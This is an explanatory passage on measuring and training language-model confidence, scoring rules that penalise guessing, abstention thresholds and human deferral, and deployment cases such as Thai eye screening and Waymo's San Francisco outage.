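Mathematical proofs provide some of the clearest evidence of progress. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science, compares a model's confidence in its proof with a separate checker's verdict. GPT-5.5 had RMS calibration errors of 17–19%, depending on how much reasoning it used. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had errors of 4–12%, and the checker accepted more of its proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 had lower errors, around 2%, but the checker accepted only about 2% of its proofs. A model could match that calibration error by giving 2%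 confidence every time, without identifying any of the acceptable proofs.

High confidence has also become more reliable in some models. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 all had average calibration errors of 0.12–0.13, but at the highest confidence level GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008, while Gemini 3.1's was 0.12. A developer who accepts only answers at that level could trust GPT-5.2's rating more than Gemini 3.1's for this kind of proof. Training may explain part of this progress, since *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that most of a model's errors had low confidence after calibration training.

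The improvement doesn't extend to every task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that look up information to answer questions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of them were right. Almost none of its other answers had lower confidence, so the figures did little to help users decide which answers to check. Claude Fable 5's figures were more spread out.

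A developer can find out which confidence score works on a particular task by marking a few hundred of the model's answers as right or wrong, then comparing the available scores by AUROC and Brier score. The test should use the exact model, prompt and languages that users will have. If the budget allows several samples per question, the developer should also look separately at the wrong answers on which all the samples agree, because asking the same model again will not catch those.

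## Training and scoring language models to admit ignorance

Besides measuring a language model's confidence, developers have tried to train the model to say "I don't know" or to state its confidence more accurately. They have also tried to change the tests that reward it for guessing.

Much of this work builds on an argument by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They define a hallucination as a plausible false statement. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

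### Why pretraining produces errors

In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate a large body of text by minimising log loss. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true, because producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from false ones.

Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Let $p(x)$ be the frequency of statement $x$ in the source of the training text and $\hat p(x)$ the probability the model gives it. The model can be used as a classifier that labels a statement valid when $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$. Let $A$ be the set of statements it labels valid. Let $m$ be the classifier's error rate on a mixture of half valid statements drawn from $p$ and half errors drawn uniformly from $E$.

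- Every error that passes has a probability above $1/|E|$. The share of errors that pass is therefore at most the total probability the model gives to those errors.
- The share of valid statements that fail is $1-p(A)$. If $\delta$ is the gap between $p(A)$ and $\hat p(A)$, this share is at most $1-\hat p(A)+\delta$. Here $1-\hat p(A)$ is the probability the model gives to everything that fails. Valid statements account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of it, and errors account for the rest.

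Adding the two shares gives $2m \le \hat p(E) + |V|/|E| + \delta$, so the model's error rate is

$$\hat p(E) \ge 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is below 0.3%. If the training text contains nothing about a person's birthday, the classifier can only guess, so $m$ is close to 50% and nearly every date the model gives for that person will be wrong. The last term, $\delta$, is a weak measure of miscalibration. Pretraining keeps it small, because a model that gave the statements in $A$ too much or too little probability overall could lower its log loss by rescaling their probabilities.

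The training text also indicates roughly how many such gaps there are. Suppose it contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates that about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people who haven't appeared yet. A calibrated pretrained model should therefore give wrong answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions from the same source.

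Missing facts are only one cause of errors. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word in the question shows there is only one. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spells the word out and counts reliably. Errors also come from false statements in the training text and from questions unlike anything in it.

None of this makes hallucinations inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would imitate the training text poorly. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but models can abstain on those.

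### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Further training after pretraining, called post-training, could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks developers compete on discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer rated fair that contains hallucinations.

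Their remedy is to make wrong answers cost points. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $k$ points and abstaining earns 0. If the answer has a probability $q$ of being right, answering pays when

$$q - (1-q)k > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

For answering to pay only above a chosen threshold $t$, set $k/(1+k) = t$, which gives

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 for the 75% threshold.) With a penalty of 3, an answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$. One that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of $0.6 - 1.2 = -0.6$, so the model should abstain.

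Some human exams have used similar penalties for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the confidence threshold in the prompt. A single model could then score best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. If the penalty were hidden, the top model would vary from test to test, depending on how readily each model guesses. They also propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored, including the coding test SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore when every other test rewards guessing.

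### Objections to the penalty rule

The rule assumes that the model has a usable estimate of its own chance of being right. If a model is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will answer under the 75% rule and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. A penalty gives developers a reason to fix this overconfidence, but it doesn't give the model a more accurate estimate.

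Scoring with a fixed threshold also treats all mistakes alike. A date that is one day off gets the same penalty as an invented court case, and a long biography with one false detail counts as wrong. There is no natural way to score a cautious answer such as "sometime in autumn". Kalai and colleagues concede these points, and also that the ideal penalty would depend on how much harm a mistake does in each use. They defend fixed thresholds as a practical compromise that at least allows for "I don't know".

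The rule is still needed when a model can search the web. The model can look up a birthday instead of guessing it, but searches sometimes fail, and right-or-wrong grading then rewards a guess just as it does without search.

Grading may explain less than the paper suggests. The paper proves that guessing maximises the score under right-or-wrong grading, but it doesn't show how much such grading has shaped actual models. If grading were the main cause of guessing, models from companies that compete on the same benchmarks should guess about equally often.

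### AA-Omniscience

They don't, according to a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The benchmark has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its index adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions:

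$$\text{Index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{questions}}$$

It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right:

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{abstained}}$$

Suppose two models each receive 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Index | Hallucination rate | Wrong among answers given | Score if a mistake costs 3 |
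|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Model B | 30 | 7 | 63 | 23 | 10% | 19% | 9 |

Model A has a higher index because it answers more questions correctly, and Model B has a lower hallucination rate because it abstains on most of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The chance that an answer is wrong is 25% for A and 19% for B. These figures differ much less than the hallucination rates, which are easy to misread as that chance.

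The index deducts 1 point for a mistake, which implies a threshold of 50%. Model B would overtake Model A if the penalty were more than about 2.3 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 70%. The index alone is therefore a poor guide for someone who needs reliable answers. So is the hallucination rate, since a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' launch post, reported that all but three of the tested models gave more wrong answers than right ones when the benchmark launched in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with an index of 4.8. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, which the post gives as both 26% and 28%, less than a third of GPT-5's. Anthropic and OpenAI competed on much the same right-or-wrong benchmarks, so grading cannot fully explain why models guess. Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead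 despite a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

Scores have since risen sharply. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page lists GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. A revised version from October 2026 lowered most models' scores by dropping questions that had become too easy. On that version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

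The published figures are enough to work out roughly how the leading models got their scores. Figures marked with a tilde are calculated from the others.

| Model | Questions | Index | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 4.8 | 36% | ~31% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 43 | 67% | ~24% | ~73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Revised | 46 | 68% | ~22% | ~69% |
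| Gemini 4 Carbon | Revised | 54 | ~59% | ~5% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 scores far higher than Claude 4.1 Opus because it answers more questions correctly. It is less likely than Opus to abstain on a question it can't answer correctly, though the questions it gets wrong may be ones on which mistakes are harder to notice. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1 but gives less than a quarter as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

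Developers now have more reason to care about such differences, because Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in its general ranking of models. This partly meets Kalai and colleagues' demand that leading scoreboards stop rewarding guesses, although the other tests in the ranking keep their own scoring rules.

### How later training changes calibration

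Post-training can damage the calibration that pretraining produced. GPT-4, from 2023, is an early example. OpenAI's plots, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but that the match was much worse afterwards. Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely, instead of pushing the model to match the frequencies in the training text as pretraining does.

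Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar pattern in four families of small open models whose intermediate training stages were public. Each model first learned to imitate example answers and then trained on preferences between answers. In the second stage, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9 percentage points on average, while accuracy barely changed. The confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as they had before preference training. After temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence using a single constant, the calibration errors of the two stages differed by at most 0.015. Preference training had therefore mostly made the probabilities more extreme.

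Developers can also build calibration into the reward. Let $r$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $c$ be the model's stated confidence. One natural reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty:

$$\text{reward} = r - (c-r)^2$$

If an answer has probability $q$ of being right and the model states confidence $c$, the expected reward is $q^2 - (c-q)^2$. The model maximises this by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. The reward is 1 for a right answer at 100% confidence, −1 for a wrong answer at 100%, and 0 for a wrong answer at 0%.

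This reward is closely related to the penalty rule. Multiply the penalty rule's scores by $1-t$, so that a right answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one loses $t$ and abstaining still earns 0. If the model answers whenever its confidence exceeds $t$, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

$$\int_0^c (r-t)\,dt = rc - \frac{c^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\big[r - (c-r)^2\big]$$

which is half the calibration reward. Testing a model at many thresholds therefore measures its confidence as a whole, while a single threshold checks only which answers fall on either side of it.

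Results of such training have been mixed. As noted earlier, *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* found that after calibration training, most of a model's remaining errors had low confidence. But Moon cites work by Che and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning with penalties could make a model abstain on everything. This could happen because abstaining raises a model's average score if it is right less often than the threshold requires. Once it always abstains, every attempt earns 0 points, so it can learn nothing more from the rewards.

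Fine-tuning on confidence figures can fail in a similar way. Moon trained three copies of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to state recalibrated probabilities. Two learned to state 29% confidence for about 99% of their answers. Their Brier scores improved because the original model had almost always stated certainty, but a constant figure cannot help a user decide which answers to check. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which used 14 different values, though Moon ran that test only once.

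### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Even when confidence training succeeds, the model may have learned something other than how likely it is to be right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied this in ten small open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral. The models answered multiple-choice questions on medicine, arithmetic, and science and other academic subjects, without writing out their reasoning.

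They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They compared this with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, whether or not the favoured option is correct. If $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities over $M$ options,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is correct and 1% if another is.

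Yax and colleagues trained each model, together with a probe on its last layer, to predict its accuracy before answering. They held out whole topics for testing, such as philosophy and ophthalmology. Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on these topics. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73, and the correlation improved for every model on every dataset. The comparison is slightly uneven because it sets stated confidence against a probe.

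On most held-out topics, however, the trained confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The predictions were good where the model reliably chose the right answer but far too high on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong one. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for blind guessing, although its true accuracy was lower on many questions.

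Arithmetic gave the opposite result. On held-out problems, the same model's trained confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. But the held-out problems were easy multiplications, and the training set contained harder multiplications and easy additions and subtractions. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence followed consistency again. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was in meaning from the training questions, the more closely confidence tended to match consistency rather than accuracy.

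The models learned to track consistency early in training. Later, they learned to predict their accuracy on the science and medicine training questions almost perfectly, but this ability didn't carry over to the held-out topics. Yax and colleagues suggest that the models had learned how well they do on particular kinds of question, much as an outside observer could.

The probe may have simply read consistency from the last layer, which directly determines the answer probabilities, so the researchers repeated the training with a probe halfway through the network. The correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and the close match between confidence and accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared, but confidence still followed consistency on science and medicine.

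Consistency is still a useful signal on unfamiliar topics, because a model that switches between options is often wrong. But it cannot reveal a mistake the model makes consistently, a weakness it shares with repeated sampling. The study doesn't show whether larger models, or models that reason before answering, have the same limit.

### Do models follow a stated scoring rule?

Kalai and colleagues' remedy also requires models to adjust to the threshold in the prompt. Moon tested this in November 2026 on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, covering three training stages in each of four model families. The prompt stated that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $t$. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives 1, $-t/(1-t)$ and 0, so this is the penalty rule on a different scale.

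At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of trivia questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. The models still did not seem to be following the scoring rule, since tightening the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

With the line added, the models already abstained on 93% of questions at the 50% threshold, which left little room for an increase. But four other models, which abstained on 38–66% of questions, also increased abstention by at most 3.4 points. Without the line, some decisions were inconsistent with each other. A model that follows the rule and has fixed confidence in each answer should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a stricter one, but one version did so on 40% of questions, and the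 average was 13.5%.

The models' poor estimates of their own accuracy might explain this, so Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct. The prompt showed a model its own earlier answer, stated this probability, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At 70%, for example, the model should answer if the threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 90%. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention on ordinary questions still barely changed with the threshold.

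The strongest commercial models seem to respond more to the threshold. Moon reports that in a 2026 case study by Kalai's group, four of them abstained more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, all four still scored worse than a model that always abstains.

Training on the rule helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%, and also tested it at others. It answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the more lenient 30%. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering fewer questions as the threshold rose (64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%), though Moon trained only one copy. Both versions were sensitive to wording. When Moon added a request to keep replies to a few words, each answered about 93% of questions at the 75% threshold.

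A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each of the 12 versions, in a fresh chat, whether its answer was correct, then used labelled questions to recalibrate the probability it assigned to "true". The system released only answers whose recalibrated probability exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, it answered 46% of questions, and 71% of those answers were right. At 75%, it answered 17% of questions, with 82% right, and at 90%, it answered 4%, with 89% right.

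With this method, a stricter threshold never leads to more answers, but its results depend on the questions used for recalibration. When Moon recalibrated on the trivia collection TriviaQA and tested on another, PopQA, the system answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than if it had abstained on every question.

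## Deciding when a system should abstain and who takes over

The best confidence threshold for abstaining depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much of a burden it is to hand the case to someone else. The developer also has to plan for the cases that fall below the threshold, because a single change in the inputs can produce more of them than the staff can handle.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule, which Chow published in 1970, compares the expected cost of answering with the cost of abstaining. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 20 units, and a human review costs 1 unit and always gives the right answer. If the system's answer has a probability $q$ of being right, it should abstain when

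$$20(1-q) > 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q < 0.95$$

In general, the confidence threshold is $1-c$, where $c$ is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets $c$ differ from case to case. If a mistake costs 20 units and a review at night costs 4, the threshold at night is 80%. The penalty rule for language models uses the same calculation on a different scale.

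Overconfidence can make the system answer cases it should send to review. Suppose it states 97% confidence in answers that are right only 85% of the time. It gives these answers because their expected cost appears to be $20 \times 0.03 = 0.6$, which is less than the review cost of 1. Their true expected cost is $20 \times 0.15 = 3$, so answering 1,000 such cases has an expected cost of 3,000 units, compared with 1,000 for reviewing them. Underconfidence does less harm with these costs, because an unnecessary review wastes at most 1 unit, while an answer that should have gone to review can waste up to 19.

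*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision to abstain depends only on which side of the threshold the true probability falls, so not every calibration error matters. A system that assigns 99% confidence to answers that are right 96% of the time is overconfident, but it still makes the right decision if the threshold is below 96%. Developers should therefore check accuracy among the answers just above the threshold, because a low ECE over all cases doesn't guarantee that those answers are accurate enough.

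The rule also does not account for how many cases staff can review. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes methods that minimise cost while keeping the share of abstentions below a fixed limit. If reviewers can check 50 cases a day and 80 fall below 95% confidence, the system should send them the 50 with the lowest confidence, provided all mistakes are equally serious. It must then answer the other 30 itself or make them wait.

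### Guaranteeing an error rate among the answers

Selective prediction means answering some cases and abstaining on the rest. A developer who cannot put a price on mistakes can instead limit the share of wrong answers among those the system gives. To test whether a threshold meets a 5% limit:

1. Run the system on labelled calibration cases that played no part in training.
2. Count the cases $n$ that it answers at this threshold and the number $k$ that it gets wrong.
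3. Find the error rate $r$ at which $k$ or fewer mistakes would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,r^{j}(1-r)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

4. Accept the threshold if $r$ is at most 5%.

If a system makes no mistakes, 59 answered cases are enough to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%, because a system with a 5% error rate would get all 59 right only $0.95^{59} = 4.8\%$ of the time. If it makes one mistake, the developer needs 93 answered cases, and if it makes four, 181.

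Testing many thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. One solution is to test them in an order fixed in advance, from strictest to most lenient, and stop at the first failure. The developer then accepts a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

The limit applies to the average answer, so a system can meet it while answering cases that should have gone to review. Suppose the system answers 900 easy cases with 99% accuracy and 100 hard ones with 60% accuracy. Its error rate is 4.9%, within the limit, but answering each hard case has an expected cost of 8 units, while a review would cost 1. If the developer knows the costs, it is better to set the threshold by Chow's rule and use the guarantee as a check.

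Like a conformal guarantee, this guarantee can fail after a shift. Suppose the system gets 2% of its answers wrong on images from the old scanner and 15% wrong on images from a new one. When half of its answers are for images from the new scanner, its overall error rate will be 8.5%, but the threshold and the calibration record will look the same as before.

### Deferring to a person

Real reviewers make mistakes too. Let $h$ be the probability that the reviewer is right about a particular case. Handing the case over then costs $1 + 20(1-h)$, so it pays only when

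$$h - q > 0.05$$

| Case | System right | Reviewer right | Cost of answering | Cost of handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred scan | 70% | 72% | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Rare disease | 90% | 98% | 2.0 | 1.4 |

A system that uses a confidence threshold would hand over a blurred scan before a scan showing a rare disease, because its confidence is lower on the blurred scan. But the rare disease is the better case to hand over, since the reviewer can hardly read the blurred scan either.

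In learning to defer, the developer trains the system to make this comparison. The training data must include both the correct answer and a person's answer for each case, which makes them expensive. Some methods train a separate model to decide whether the system or a person should answer. Others train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that the classifier can specialise in cases that people find hard.

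A deferral rule relies on calibration data for both the system's accuracy and the reviewers' accuracy, and either can change. If reviewers are right about the rare disease 98% of the time in a quiet week but only 92% when rushed, the expected loss from handing over a case when they are rushed is 2.6 units, which is more than the expected loss from answering. A rule learned in the quiet week would still hand the case over.

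### Whether people use displayed confidence well

Many systems don't abstain, but show an answer with a confidence figure and leave the decision to the user. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve because they also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence. In another study it reviews, cautious wording made people accept fewer answers but did not improve their accuracy.

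People can learn to correct for an overconfident AI if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour in a cloud of dots. The colours were in fact tied, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned after each of 50 trials whether their judgement was correct. Those with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten.

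Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula for the accuracy $v$ that a person infers from a displayed confidence $c$:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's general trust and $w$ is how strongly they respond to the displayed confidence. At the start, the average participant treated a displayed 50% as about 65%. After each trial, $b$ and $w$ change in proportion to the gap between what happened and what the person expected. A wrong answer at 90% confidence therefore lowers both.

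Another group saw a reversed signal, in which high confidence usually meant a wrong answer. In the last 20 trials, 44% of that group still judged no more than 60% of answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15% of people in the other groups. Learning would probably be slower in a hospital. Participants saw about 25 wrong answers in nine minutes, while a doctor using a system that is right 95% of the time would see two or three in 50 cases and might wait months to find out which they were.

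Calibrating the probabilities shown to people may not change their decisions much. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed people forecasts of rain and of loan repayment, then asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve the loan. Calibration cut the rain model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008, but calibration alone did not bring people's decisions closer to the forecasts.

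The researchers then allowed for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a model of decision-making from behavioural economics, a displayed probability $p$ feels like

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.71$, the value they used for Americans, 90% feels like 79% and 5% feels like 11%. They therefore displayed about 90% when the calibrated probability was 79%. This made people's decisions follow the forecasts significantly more closely, although they did not report more trust in the model. Following a forecast more closely helps only when the forecast is good. The altered figures are also no longer calibrated, so anyone who puts them into Chow's rule will answer too many cases.

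Other experiments gave mixed results on how much displayed confidence matters. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and its effect depended on the quality of the explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people felt more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, and the AI's certainty affected their confidence more than the correctness of its advice did. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations also raised people's confidence but left their accuracy at about 49%, far below the 76% that participants had been told the AI achieved.

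Professionals can rely on an AI too little or too much. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were initially wrong switched to the AI's correct advice only 10% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time. By contrast, clinicians in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* were right in 62.5% of cases when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40% when it suggested a wrong one. Both results show why a developer cannot assume that a reviewer will catch the system's mistakes, although neither tests a confidence display directly. The developer should measure the accuracy of the reviewers alone, the system alone and the two together, on a set of cases that includes some confident mistakes.

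### Why abstentions arrive together

Suppose a hospital's system reads 1,000 scans a day and abstains on 2% of them, or 20 a day. If the abstentions are independent, the daily number has a standard deviation of about 4, and staff who can review 30 a day will rarely fall behind. But one new scanner or disease can make many scans unfamiliar at once. If the abstentions on any two scans have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the daily number is

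$$N p(1-p)\big[1 + (N-1)\rho\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of scans and $p$ is the abstention rate. With a correlation of only 0.05, the standard deviation rises from 4 to about 32, although the average is still 20 a day.

Now suppose a software update to the scanners raises the abstention rate to 15%. The reviewers receive 150 scans a day and can check 30, so after three days 360 are waiting. A scan that joins the end of the queue will wait 12 days. Once someone fixes the software, the reviewers can check only ten more scans a day than they receive, so they need 36 days to clear the backlog.

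Delay also changes the right threshold. If waiting raises the cost of a review from 1 unit to 5, Chow's rule lowers the threshold from 95% to 75%, which would shorten the queue. But the confidence figures are least reliable on the scans causing the queue, so it may be safer to go back to the old software, send scans to another hospital or accept fewer patients until the reviewers catch up.

### Eye screening in Thailand

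Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease is an early example of too many abstentions. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. They found a conflict between the image quality the system required and what clinics with limited resources could achieve.

MIT Technology Review's article on the study, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones to protect its accuracy. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse believed the image showed no disease. Some nurses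 spent time retaking or editing photographs.

Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and aimed to screen 60% of those people each year. If the programme had referred a fifth of its patients nationwide to a specialist because of poor images, each specialist would have had 2,700 extra appointments a year. An image quality threshold that seems cautious for a single patient can therefore produce more referrals than a country's specialists can handle.

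In a larger study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. It detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, for reasons that included disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images. Handing the decision to a specialist might not have improved accuracy on clear images, but it could help when an image is ungradable, because the specialist can examine the patient's eye directly.

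### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog that added to congestion.

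In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that a car waits until a remote worker deals with its request. The city gave its own account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two documents give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic lights fail, but the cars have no notable trouble at them for several hours, by Waymo's account |
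| About 2:20 PM | Firefighters at the substation where the outage began have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and replies slow down |
| 5:14 PM | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 PM | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |

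Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some later reports, including one by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. Not all the stops happened at dark signals, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while SFMTA counted at least four.

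The outage also increased demand for human help elsewhere. The city's 911 operators received 3,978 calls, compared with a daily average of 2,785, though most had nothing to do with driverless cars. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city believes many more went unrecorded because staff were too busy to write them down.

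Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). The 7,000 crossings support this view. Asking for confirmation is sensible for one car at one junction, where the reply usually comes quickly. When hundreds of cars ask during the same blackout, each request lengthens the wait for the others, and a waiting car can block an ambulance. Waymo introduced the rule early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and has since begun adapting it to the size of its fleet.

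It is hard to judge how many remote workers would have been enough. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo had 70 for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. But according to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined at a March 2026 hearing to give the ratio of operators to cars or to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about failed traffic lights. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This is probably more effective than hiring enough people to answer every request, because one decision about the blackout can replace many confirmations. However, a car that asks less often may also fail to ask when something else is wrong at a junction, such as when a police officer is directing traffic.

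San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to scale their emergency plans with fleet size and test them in exercises with city agencies. Developers of other systems can run a similar exercise by feeding the system its hardest shifted test data at the rate it would receive cases in use, then comparing the number of abstentions per hour with the number reviewers can handle. Under a large shift, a system may abstain on most cases, as weighted CQR did in Lawal and colleagues' benchmark. The developer therefore also needs a safe default for when nobody replies in time, such as having a car pull over out of traffic.

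## Monitoring a system after deployment

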